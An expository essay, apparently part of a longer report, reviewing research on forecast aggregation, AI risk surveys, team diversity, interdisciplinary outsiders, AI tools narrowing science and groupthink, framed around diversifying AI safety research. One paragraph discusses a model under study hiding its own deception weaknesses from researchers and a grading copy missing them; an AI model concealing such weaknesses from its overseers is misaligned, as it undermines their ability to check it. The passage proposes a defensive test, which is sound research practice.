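If a crowd's members differ greatly in skill, it may be better to average only the best. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on real events. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the professionals, which is a statistical tie. Including the other 264 bots added more opinions but widened the gap to 12.08 points.

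Teams can also be chosen for both skill and independent errors. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method for picking three models out of eleven to answer multiple-choice questions. Random teams got 71.9 per cent right, teams of the individually most accurate models got 74.7 per cent, and teams picked for both accuracy and failing on different questions got 75.5 per cent. Most of the improvement came from ability, with a smaller but consistent gain from diversity. All eleven models were of similar size, so choosing for diversity may have meant giving up less ability than it would in a crowd of 274 bots.

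Both methods need a track record on similar questions, and forecasters with a good record in one area can still share an error in another. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts and others superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions to be settled. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But both groups underestimated AI. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters gave them only 9.7 per cent. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance.

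Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts covering the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies were almost the only people who had expected too much, and they were only slightly too high. Including their forecasts would have pulled the average towards the truth, as the forecast of 32 does in the table. Many people discounted these forecasts because the company heads were selling the product. Their suspicion was reasonable, but discounting the forecasts removed the main source of errors in the other direction.

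### Forecasts of AI risk

There is no track record for the gravest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers its survey from May and June 2026, in which the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent.

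Estimates are much lower for a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares the experts' median with that of four leading AI models, which answered a similar question in September:

| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The models' own forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Four models are a very small crowd, and they probably amount to fewer than four independent forecasts.

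Another panel was far more pessimistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks each a more than 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The forecasts of the institute's experts implied only about a 15 per cent chance by 2031 that AI of any kind would cause $100 billion in damage or as few as 50 deaths. Panels this large average out most personal quirks, so the gap is more likely to come from whom the organisers invited or how they worded the questions, which averaging doesn't correct.

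A median also hides disagreement within a panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. When probabilities are tiny, the method of averaging can matter more than the number of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The ordinary mean of these figures is about 10 per cent, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5 per cent. Either average, if reported as the crowd's view, might be one that almost nobody in the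 crowd holds.

### Shared errors or shared knowledge

Many AI safety researchers have read the same texts and know one another. If most of them also give similar estimates of risk, they may have learned the same facts, picked up the same mistake, or both. Suppose ten forecasters have errors with a variance of 100 and a correlation of 0.1. They all read a report that cuts the variance to 40 but raises the correlation to 0.5, because they now share the report's mistakes. Each forecaster is now more accurate, but the error variance of the group's average rises from 19 to 22. With only two forecasters, it would fall from 55 to 30. A shared reading list can therefore make individuals and small teams more accurate but a large panel slightly less accurate.

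Agreement among forecasters doesn't show which effect is stronger, because people who know the right answer also agree. A direct test needs questions with known outcomes. Researchers could compare forecasters who share a reading list with equally skilled forecasters who don't, and see whether the first group's errors correlate more. They would also need to check whether the list made its readers more accurate. Even separate social circles may not make errors independent, since experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

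That test is of limited use for catastrophes. In the same tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their beliefs about long-term risks, so short-run accuracy gave little reason to trust either the worried or the unworried more.

People who are learning should revise most when they were most wrong, whereas people who are conforming should move towards the majority whether or not it is right. After Li and colleagues showed contributors the results, the people's explanations became about 12 per cent less varied, and the people who had predicted worst revised most, so that loss of diversity looks like learning. The AI models revised their explanations 42 per cent more than people did, but how much they revised had no clear relation to how wrong they had been.

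Forecasts of AI's importance have converged in a similar way. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* uses a scale on which 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 is a technology of the century. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in the earlier tournament, raised their forecast more. This is consistent with learning, but both groups could also have been reacting to the same news coverage.

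An organisation could examine its own forecasts by collecting them privately before any discussion, which limits pressure to conform, and asking each person which evidence influenced them most. If forty estimates rest on the same two arguments, the organisation should treat them as closer to two opinions than forty. It could then give those arguments to capable outsiders and ask for their estimates. If the outsiders find the arguments sound and reach similar numbers, the insiders' agreement probably reflects knowledge. If they understand the arguments but reach very different numbers, something other than the arguments may explain the insiders' agreement, and the outsiders' forecasts are worth adding to the average.

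## What experiments and meta-analyses of teams find

People can pool forecasts without meeting, but most research requires them to work together. Premise 3 of the argument for diversifying AI safety is that real groups perform as the theory predicts. Researchers have compared more and less diverse teams since the 1960s and found that, on average, they perform almost equally well.

### The average effect

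*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, on the subject. It is a registered report, meaning a journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected their data, so they had less freedom to choose methods that gave a particular result. They searched in 13 languages and found 615 reports containing 2,638 correlations between a team's diversity and its performance.

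| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range of 80% of true correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 | −0.18 to 0.21 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, type of degree | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 | −0.17 to 0.21 |
| Job-related | Length of service, job function | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 | −0.15 to 0.23 |
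| All | | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 | −0.17 to 0.22 |

A correlation of 0.1 explains 1 per cent of the variance in performance between teams (0.1² = 0.01). Wallrich and colleagues chose 0.1 in advance as the smallest correlation that would matter in practice, and their data ruled out an average that large for each of the three kinds of diversity. The average correlation for cognitive diversity explains about 0.04 per cent of the variance. If diversity and performance follow bell curves, the more cognitively diverse of two randomly chosen teams would do better about 50.6 per cent of the time.

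The "cognitive" category here is loose, mostly covering education, along with values, personality and intelligence. A degree is only an indirect sign of how someone approaches a problem. Differences in degree subject and job function, which probably come closest to differences in knowledge and method, both had small positive correlations with performance. Differences in values and level of education had no detectable correlation with performance.

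The theory predicts larger gains on harder and more creative work, and the data weakly support this. Cognitive and job-related diversity correlated more positively with performance when tasks were complex, but demographic diversity did not. The average correlation for all kinds of diversity was 0.058 among research and development teams, compared with 0.020 among other teams. It was 0.056 for outcomes involving creativity or innovation. These averages are more than twice those for other teams and outcomes, but each explains only about 0.3 per cent of the variance. Complexity was also measured crudely, by how much education or expertise a job required, so professional sports teams counted as doing highly complex work.

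### What an average near zero can hide

Diversity could still matter in some cases, even with an average correlation of 0.02. If the true correlations for cognitive diversity follow a bell curve, the 80 per cent range implies that about 30 per cent are above 0.1 and about 20 per cent are below −0.1. Wallrich and colleagues mention two studies of US federal agencies, one of which linked ethnic diversity to better performance and the other to worse.

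It is hard to predict which result a team will get. Each condition that Wallrich and colleagues had planned to test, including task complexity, explained less than 5 per cent of the variation between results. How long teams had existed and how much their members depended on one another made little difference. Other conditions that might matter, such as whether members felt safe to speak up, remain untested because too few studies recorded them.

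About 92 per cent of the variation was among correlations from the same sample, and less than 2 per cent was between samples. The same set of teams may therefore benefit from one kind of difference and be harmed by another. In an earlier meta-analysis that Wallrich and colleagues summarise, teams whose members varied more in conscientiousness performed worse, with a correlation of −0.24, plausibly because a careless colleague does not complement a careful one. A manager may learn more by asking which differences help with which results than by asking whether a certain type of organisation benefits from diversity.

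Reading only the studies written to test the benefits of diversity gives too favourable an impression. Studies that set out to test a link between diversity and performance reported more positive correlations than studies that recorded both for some other purpose. Wallrich and colleagues also estimated that only about a third of the expected significant negative correlations for demographic diversity had been published.

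### More information or more division

The leading explanation for the mixed results is the categorization-elaboration model, which van Knippenberg and colleagues proposed in 2004. Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues (2025), in *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects*, describe how it combines two older ideas. Diverse teams have more information to exchange and integrate, a process the model calls elaboration. But members may sort one another into "us" and "them", and any resulting hostility stops them from using that information. Suppose two chemists and two economists are designing a carbon tax. They have more relevant knowledge between them than four economists would. But if the pairs come to distrust each other, the economists may never hear which emissions are hard to measure.

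On this account, diversity might appear to do nothing because a large benefit and a large cost cancel out. If so, diversity should noticeably increase both the use of information and social division. Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor tested this in *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance*, using 218 studies that covered 37,192 teams and six kinds of diversity: gender, age, ethnicity, education, job function and experience.

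The results supported half of the account. Teams that exchanged and used more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.27 for objective measures of performance. Socially divided teams performed worse (−0.30) and used much less information (−0.58), so division does seem to harm teams. But diversity had almost no relation to information use or division. Its twelve correlations with them all lay between −0.08 and 0.06, and none was statistically significant.

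This counts against two large effects cancelling out, but the test had weaknesses. Each of the twelve correlations came from only 7 to 19 studies, and few measured social division directly, so Reineke and colleagues mostly had to infer it from low cohesion or commitment. Reinert and colleagues reviewed 172 studies and found that researchers often cited the model without measuring what it describes, particularly how social division and the use of information affect each other. Wallrich and colleagues summarise another meta-analysis, in which differences in personality, values and culture were correlated with more conflict (0.14) and worse teamwork (−0.13), but had almost no correlation with performance.

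### Does disagreement help?

People with different assumptions can expose one another's mistakes only if they disagree openly. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2026), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, combined 268 samples of teams to find out how disagreement relates to performance. They distinguished four types of conflict:

- Task conflict, about the content and goals of the work, had an average correlation of −0.09 with performance.
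- Relationship conflict, or personal friction, had one of −0.28.
- Process conflict, about how to carry out the work, had one of −0.33.
- Status conflict, about members' rank in the team, had one of −0.38.

Task conflict is the type of conflict that should help. A 2003 meta-analysis put its correlation with team performance at −0.23, and one in 2012 put it at −0.01. The correlations in the 2012 analysis again varied widely, with 80 per cent of the true values between −0.48 and 0.30. If they follow a bell curve, task conflict goes with better performance in nearly 40 per cent of settings.

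Even the negative average correlation may not show that disagreement does harm, since people on a failing team have more to argue about. Yuan and colleagues found that the correlation was 0.14 less negative when researchers measured conflict before performance rather than both at once, and 0.18 less negative when someone outside the team judged performance. Both differences are larger than the average correlation. The correlation was also 0.29 more positive in studies that measured task conflict with a newer questionnaire than in those that used the standard one.

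Task conflict did the most damage when it came with personal conflict, perhaps because people took criticism of their work as hostility. Across 45 studies of 3,218 teams, DeChurch and colleagues (2013) found that how teams handled their differences explained a further 13 per cent of the variance in performance, after accounting for the amount of task and relationship conflict. That is far more than team composition explains in the data from Wallrich and colleagues, although successful teams may also find it easier to handle disagreements well.

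### Collective intelligence

Researchers have also asked whether some groups are good at most things, as some individuals are. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*.

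Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. In the second, 152 groups of two to five people did puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral decisions. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for much of this pattern. It correlated only 0.15 with members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the most intelligent member's score. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions and shared speaking turns more equally.

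The finding isn't direct evidence that diversity helps groups, though it is often cited in favour of diversity. A group of people who think alike could also listen well and share the conversation. If the finding is right, it mainly shows that an employer can't build the best group just by hiring the people with the highest test scores.

Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three new studies with 312 people, in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They did find a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better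 than its members' skill did. Their analysis is much larger than the earlier ones, but Woolley and Malone, who co-wrote it, had also co-written the paper that first reported the factor. The existence of some general factor now looks fairly secure, but it is less clear how much of it comes from members' own intelligence.

### Too much variety

Performance may also rise with diversity up to a point and then fall. Suppose teams with low, medium and high diversity score 4, 6 and 4. The correlation between diversity and performance is zero, even though moving from low to medium diversity would raise a team's score by half.

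Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues (2019) found a curve of this kind, an inverted U, in *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams*. They studied 98 teams with varying degrees of difference in how members take in, organise and process information. Collective intelligence was highest in teams with moderate variety, and teams with higher collective intelligence learned faster in a coordination game. One plausible reason is that people with very similar styles miss the same things, while people with very different styles struggle to understand each other. Cognitive style is a much closer measure of cognitive diversity than education or job function, so the result is more relevant than most, but 98 teams is a small sample for estimating where the curve peaks.

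Evidence that diversity has a curved relationship with team performance is weaker than it looks. Of the 534 English-language reports that Wallrich and colleagues included, only 33 tested for a curve. Among the 26 that predicted one, most found at least partial support, usually for an inverted U. But some researchers had predicted the opposite shape, in which moderately diverse teams do worst because they split into a few rival camps. Nearly all the studies also used a test that can't distinguish a curve that turns down from one that levels off. The difference matters a lot in practice, because if the curve only levels off, adding more diversity is wasteful but harmless.

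### Members' ability compared with their mix

*Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (Higashi, 2026) compared the effect of members' average ability with the effect of how they were combined. It reanalysed three sets of experiments with 621, 128 and 1,133 participants. Participants tracked a moving target in a virtual landscape, searched for hidden rewards in the video game Minecraft, or looked for an invisible scoring zone on a screen.

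Members' individual behaviour or scores predicted how well their group would do, with a correlation of 0.55 in all three datasets. In the Minecraft experiment, for example, the prediction was the average reward that members had earned when playing alone. Adding information about how much the members of each group differed did not improve the predictions, and Higashi concluded that any effect of the mix of members would change the correlation by at most 0.06. That limit still allows a noticeable effect, because an increase from 0.55 to 0.61 would raise the variance explained from 30 to 37 per cent.

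Higashi warns that the result applies only to the traits analyzed, such as how people move and whom they follow, and to searching and tracking tasks lasting 2 to 15 minutes. Most reports of a benefit from diversity concern problems where members can contribute different knowledge and perspectives, which they have little opportunity to do when moving around a virtual field.

People differed consistently in how readily they followed others who were succeeding, but even in these simple games, how they behaved when alone did not predict this at all. An organisation that wants to know whether someone will learn from capable colleagues may have to watch them work in a group.

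The table compares the main effects from this research.

| What varies between groups | Outcome | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive diversity (Wallrich and colleagues) | Performance of work teams | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Any diversity, R&D teams (Wallrich and colleagues) | Performance of R&D teams | 0.06 | 0.3% |
| Task conflict (Yuan and colleagues) | Team performance | −0.09 | 0.8% |
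| Average intelligence (Woolley and colleagues) | Collective intelligence | 0.15 | 2% |
| Use of information (Reineke and colleagues) | Objective team performance | 0.27 | 7% |
| Members' individual performance or behaviour (Higashi) | Group foraging | 0.55 | 30% |

Ability has the larger effect in this comparison, but the comparison is biased in its favour. Higashi measured people on the same task that their groups later performed, which an employer can rarely do, and only the Minecraft experiment measured them truly alone. Woolley and colleagues used general intelligence tests and found a much lower correlation. The diversity figures come largely from rough measures such as education, which make real effects look smaller. The evidence doesn't support the idea that diversity generally matters more than ability, nor does it establish how much ability a research team should give up for a colleague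 with different methods.

### Which teams the evidence covers

Wallrich and colleagues excluded most student teams, but 43 per cent of their data concerned the top managers of companies. Many of those studies judged managers by their company's profits or share price, which depend on much more than how well a dozen executives work together. When studies measured performance by financial results, the average correlation with diversity fell to 0.011. About a third of the studies that Reinert and colleagues reviewed took place in education and a fifth in laboratories, and nearly half used teams that researchers had put together for the study. People who meet for an afternoon have little time to fall out or to learn one another's vocabulary, and their different methods might start to help only after they have learned it.

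Subjective ratings of performance are another problem. In the studies that Reineke and colleagues combined, they correlated at only 0.18 with objective measures, so the two can hardly have been measuring the same thing. Wallrich and colleagues found that job-related diversity looked more helpful, and demographic diversity less helpful, when members, managers or outsiders rated performance than when it was measured objectively. Raters who expect a mix of professions to be useful, or a mix of nationalities to be awkward, may let those expectations affect their ratings.

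Few of these studies followed teams working on open research problems, where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like and success may take years to recognise. Studies of R&D teams come closest, and studies of scientists' publications cover longer periods. Most of the evidence is observational, so a team's success may have caused its diversity. Experiments avoid this problem, but Wallrich and colleagues found few, and most used artificial tasks.

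The typical study is also far too small to detect the effect that the meta-analysis found. Studies in the review by Reinert and colleagues had 85 teams on average, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.3. Detecting the 0.058 correlation found for R&D teams would take about 2,300 teams. An AI safety organisation with ten teams therefore could not tell from its own results whether it was benefiting from an effect of that size.

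## Outsiders and unusual combinations in science

Researchers have used prize contests and publication records to test whether outsiders to a field, and papers that combine ideas from distant fields, do unusually well. Companies use prize contests for problems their own scientists couldn't solve, so these problems are harder than most of those faced by the teams discussed above. Publication records show which research other scientists went on to use.

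### Prize contests

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems that 26 companies posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. The companies' own laboratories had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after several years. Anyone could enter, and the companies judged entries without knowing who wrote them. Of up to 80,000 registered scientists, 993 submitted at least one solution. Fifty-nine of them won prizes, together solving 49 of the problems.

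Some winners came from fields surprisingly far from the problem. One laboratory could not work out what an abnormality meant for the toxicity of a product, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in crystallography.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the entrants to find out whether such cases were typical, and analysed 320 replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for effort, interests and who chose to enter, they found that each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent.

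The evidence for this effect is thin. Before adjustment, the correlation between distance and winning was 0.088 and not statistically significant. The adjusted result was no longer significant when the researchers excluded people who had worked in teams. The average rating was 2.9, so the study mostly compares people inside a field with people near its boundary.

Nearly three-quarters of the winners based their entry at least partly on an existing solution, and people with fewer scientific interests did slightly better. The typical successful outsider therefore seems to have been a specialist with a method that happened to fit, like the crystallographer. Entrants read the problem before deciding whether they had anything to offer, whereas an employer who hires a crystallographer to work on toxicology has to decide without knowing whether their methods will fit. Jeppesen and Lakhani warn that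 people who felt too far from a problem probably never entered, and that beyond some point distance may become a disadvantage.

The choice of problems also favoured outsiders, because a company had no reason to post a problem its own chemists could solve. The contests therefore resemble the point in Hong and Page's model when the best solvers are all stuck in the same place. They show that outsiders can sometimes make progress from there, but not how well outsiders would do on a field's ordinary problems.

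Women who entered also seemed more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest this may be because exclusion from the centre of their professions had given them different approaches. In the survey, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. But among all 993 entrants, 9 of 113 women (8.0 per cent) and 50 of 880 men (5.7 per cent) had won, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Women were also less likely than men to enter after reading a problem, so those who did may have had stronger solutions to begin with.

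### Unusual combinations of earlier work

Publication records cover far more research than contests do. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined which journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* alongside *Experientia* much more often than chance would predict, and alongside *Life Sciences* much less often. The researchers counted a paper as conventional if its median pair of journals was more common than that of most other papers. They counted it as having some unusual pairs if at least about a tenth of its pairs were rarer than chance would predict.

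The table shows how many papers of each kind were among the 5 per cent most cited after eight years.

| | Few or no unusual pairs | Some unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional | 5.82% | 9.11% |
| Less conventional | 2.05% | 5.33% |

Uzzi and colleagues emphasise the mixture of unusual pairs and a conventional base (top right), but the two seem to be separate advantages that add up. Unusual pairs are associated with about 3.3 extra percentage points in both rows, and a conventional base with about 3.8 in both columns. Papers with unusual pairs but no conventional base did barely better than average. Citations peaked for papers that were more conventional than about 85 to 95 per cent of others.

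Presentation may partly explain this. Newton used calculus to develop the laws of gravitation but presented them in geometry, which readers already accepted. A paper that cites familiar work may reach more people who are likely to cite it, whether or not its idea is better. Citations measure how much scientists use a paper, and scientists may cite it because it is correct, because it is convenient or because they want to refute it.

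### Specialists who publish in other fields

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, looked more directly at outsiders. They analysed 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents, and compared three kinds of variety:

- how unusual a mix of fields each author had published in
- how unusual a mix of backgrounds the team had
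- how far the team's earlier publications were from the journal in which the new paper appeared, which they call an "expedition"

Expeditions had the strongest link with success. Biomedical papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10 per cent most cited of their year. Varied careers and varied teams were also linked with more citations. The link with expeditions was even stronger in physics, but it was not significant in patents. In both sciences, success was more strongly linked with specialists taking their methods to another field than with teams assembled for their variety, which fits the pattern among the contest winners.

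But these results cover only published papers, and Shi and Evans cite earlier findings that unusual work has more trouble getting grants and getting into journals. Suppose 70 of every 100 ordinary projects lead to a paper and 10 per cent of those papers become hits, which makes seven hits. If only 20 of every 100 expeditions lead to a paper and 35 per cent of those become hits, that also makes seven. Expeditions would then have a 3.5-fold advantage among published papers, but no advantage for someone deciding which kind of project to start. Nobody knows the real failure rates, because abandoned projects and rejected papers rarely leave a record.

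People who publish outside their field also differ from those who stay in it. They may be more able, more confident or better connected, and might have written highly cited papers in any field. Shi and Evans call for experiments to test whether expeditions themselves lead to highly cited papers.

Some of the citations are to papers that offer tools rather than discoveries. One of the fifteen most cited papers of all time introduced a program for searching protein and DNA databases. It drew on a very unusual mix of fields (97th percentile), but its subject matter was quite ordinary (15th percentile). Bringing a useful tool into a field is a contribution, but a different one from solving a problem that people in the field could not solve.

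Crossing disciplines doesn't always go with more citations either. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* describes a study of Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than those at the core of physics. Results may conflict partly because "interdisciplinary" doesn't always mean unusual. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* points out that cognitive science combined several disciplines decades ago, so combining them again is no longer novel.

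### What outsiders cost

InnoCentive paid only the entrants who won. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their entries and losers 33. If those averages hold for all of the roughly 1,640 submissions, entrants spent about 61,000 hours in total, or more than 1,200 for each problem solved. About 86 per cent of that time went into losing entries and was unpaid, whereas a field that pays outsiders a salary also has to pay for work that fails.

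The companies also made the problems unusually easy to approach. With InnoCentive's staff, they wrote two- or three-page statements that scientists from other fields could follow, and specified in advance what would count as a solution. By contrast, someone entering a new research field usually has to spend months learning its vocabulary and methods, and takes up the time of the people who explain them.

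Sociologists quoted by Jeppesen and Lakhani say outsiders benefit from not knowing a field's prevailing assumptions. But outsiders also don't know the field's good reasons for abandoning an idea. Insiders may have tried it years ago and never published the failure. An hour's conversation with one of them could save months of work, but it could also persuade the outsider to drop a good idea that the insider had dismissed too quickly. It is worth asking the insider what went wrong last time and whether the new version has the same fault.

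Even successful outsiders may get less recognition. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers in medicine combined unusual subject matter but drew on a less unusual mix of fields than the average paper. They suggest that prize committees undervalue work from outside their own disciplines. A young researcher who needs a job in one of those disciplines has good reason to be careful about working outside it.

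### Small and large teams

A field can also try more ideas by dividing its people into many small teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. Let i be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. Then

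D = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

The Conversation's *Want disruptive research?* reports that small teams scored higher than large ones for disruptiveness, with a visible difference even between teams of one and ten. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, suggests there that small teams take more chances because they risk less money and fewer careers.

The finding is now in serious doubt, because large teams cite more references and the index penalises long reference lists. Suppose that i is 60 and that j and k are both 20, so D is 0.4. If the paper had cited more references, ten of the 60 later papers counted in i might also cite one of the extra references, which would move them to j. Another 100 papers might cite only the extra references, which would raise k to 120. D would fall to (50 − 30) / 200 = 0.1, although the paper's ideas and influence were the same.

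*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) reproduced the small-team advantage in about 60 million publications, but found that larger teams were more disruptive after evening out the number of references across team sizes. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had reported that the small-team advantage survived an adjustment for references. They also argued that small teams' work can take a decade or more to show its influence, so counting only five years of citations can make large teams look better. Because the direction of the effect depends on the method of adjustment, the disruption index is a poor basis for preferring either size. A small team also isn't necessarily cognitively diverse, since its members may all have the same training.

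### Whether AI tools narrow research

AI tools may reduce the variety of research even as they help individual scientists. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, identified about 311,000 papers that used AI among 41.3 million in six natural sciences. They mapped each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from each batch's centre to its furthest member. The median distance was 4.63 per cent shorter for papers that used AI. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests the scientists citing AI papers engaged less with each other's work.

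Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with abundant data and was almost unrelated to a topic's popularity or funding priority.

The 4.63 per cent figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total. Papers that use electron microscopes would probably also cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't. The overall range shrinks only if scientists who take up AI give up other work that nobody else continues.

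Scientists do have an incentive to use AI. In the same study, those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. The size of this advantage is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study (2024) found that they published only 67 per cent more papers. Most of the data also concern older forms of machine learning, and the results for language models are only preliminary.

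Language models could also narrow research by giving many people similar ideas. *The convergence paradox* describes a controlled experiment in which judges found individual stories more creative when writers had access to AI, but the stories were also more alike. Li and colleagues found something similar in their study of theories about academic writing on inequality. Raters who didn't know the source preferred the AI models' theories to the human ones, although the human theories were more varied and the extra complexity of the AI theories did not make their predictions more accurate. A reviewer who judges proposals one at a time could therefore favour the AI-written one every time and end up with a less varied set.

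Tools that suggest research topics may have a built-in bias toward familiar ones. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* acknowledges that its system considered only concepts that had appeared at least nine times in the literature, so it could miss promising emerging ideas.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that AI tools could produce scientific monocultures. In an interview with Scientific American, they distinguish a monoculture of knowing, where scientists ask mainly the questions AI can answer, from a monoculture of the knower, where AI replaces people with different points of view. The results from Hao and colleagues bear on both. AI papers covered less ground, and their teams had an average of 2.0 junior scientists, compared with 2.9 for other papers. If the smaller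 number reflects fewer openings for junior scientists, newcomers from other fields will have fewer ways to enter.

Hao and colleagues left out computer science, so their figures don't cover most AI safety research. AI safety researchers could still be drawn towards topics with plenty of data in the same way. They can measure sycophancy on existing benchmarks, for example, but they have no comparable data on how people might lose control of a system more capable than any that exists.

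Unlike chemists, AI safety researchers often use the systems they are studying as tools. If a researcher asks a model how to detect deception in that same model, its suggestions may omit weaknesses that its training left unexamined. If another copy then grades the results, it may miss the same weaknesses, and the researcher could mistake the agreement for confirmation. A laboratory could check for this by having researchers write down their own tests before consulting any model. It could then collect suggested tests from the model under study and from another company's model, run all three sets, and count the faults that only one set finds.

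## Groupthink and insular research communities

A research community can also narrow its thinking if its members stop questioning what their colleagues believe. People usually call this groupthink, and critics have accused both string theorists and AI safety researchers of it. The psychologist Irving Janis, who popularised the term in 1971, used it more specifically for a sequence that begins in a close-knit group under pressure and ends in a bad decision.

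### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis used the term for what happens when members of a cohesive group want to agree so strongly that they stop assessing the alternatives realistically. His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which a CIA-organised force of Cuban exiles landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro and collapsed within three days (Warner, 1998, *Lessons Unlearned*). President Kennedy had approved the plan after meeting with some of the ablest people in American government, so Janis looked for an explanation other than stupidity.

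Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, lay out the full theory as a causal sequence:

1. The group is at least moderately cohesive, which is necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes likely if the group is also insulated from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred option, lacks a methodical way of deciding, or consists of people with the same background and ideology. Stress makes it likelier still, whether from an outside threat, a recent failure or a moral dilemma.
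2. Members begin to seek agreement for its own sake.
3. Eight symptoms appear.
4. The group decides badly. It considers too few options and objectives, doesn't re-examine its favourite or the options it rejected, gathers little information, favours whatever supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans.
5. The decision will probably fail.

The table gives Janis's examples of the symptoms. All come from the Bay of Pigs except the second, which he illustrated mainly with Vietnam.

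| Symptom | Example |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group thought it could hide the American role, even after news of the plan leaked |
| Rationalising away warnings | Officials expected six weeks of bombing to bring North Vietnam to talks, and if not, another four |
| Belief in the group's morality | Senator Fulbright voiced misgivings, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
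| Stereotypes of opponents | Advisers assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA rebut each doubt at once, and did not ask a known sceptic, Arthur Schlesinger, to vote |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected in a memo but kept quiet in meetings |
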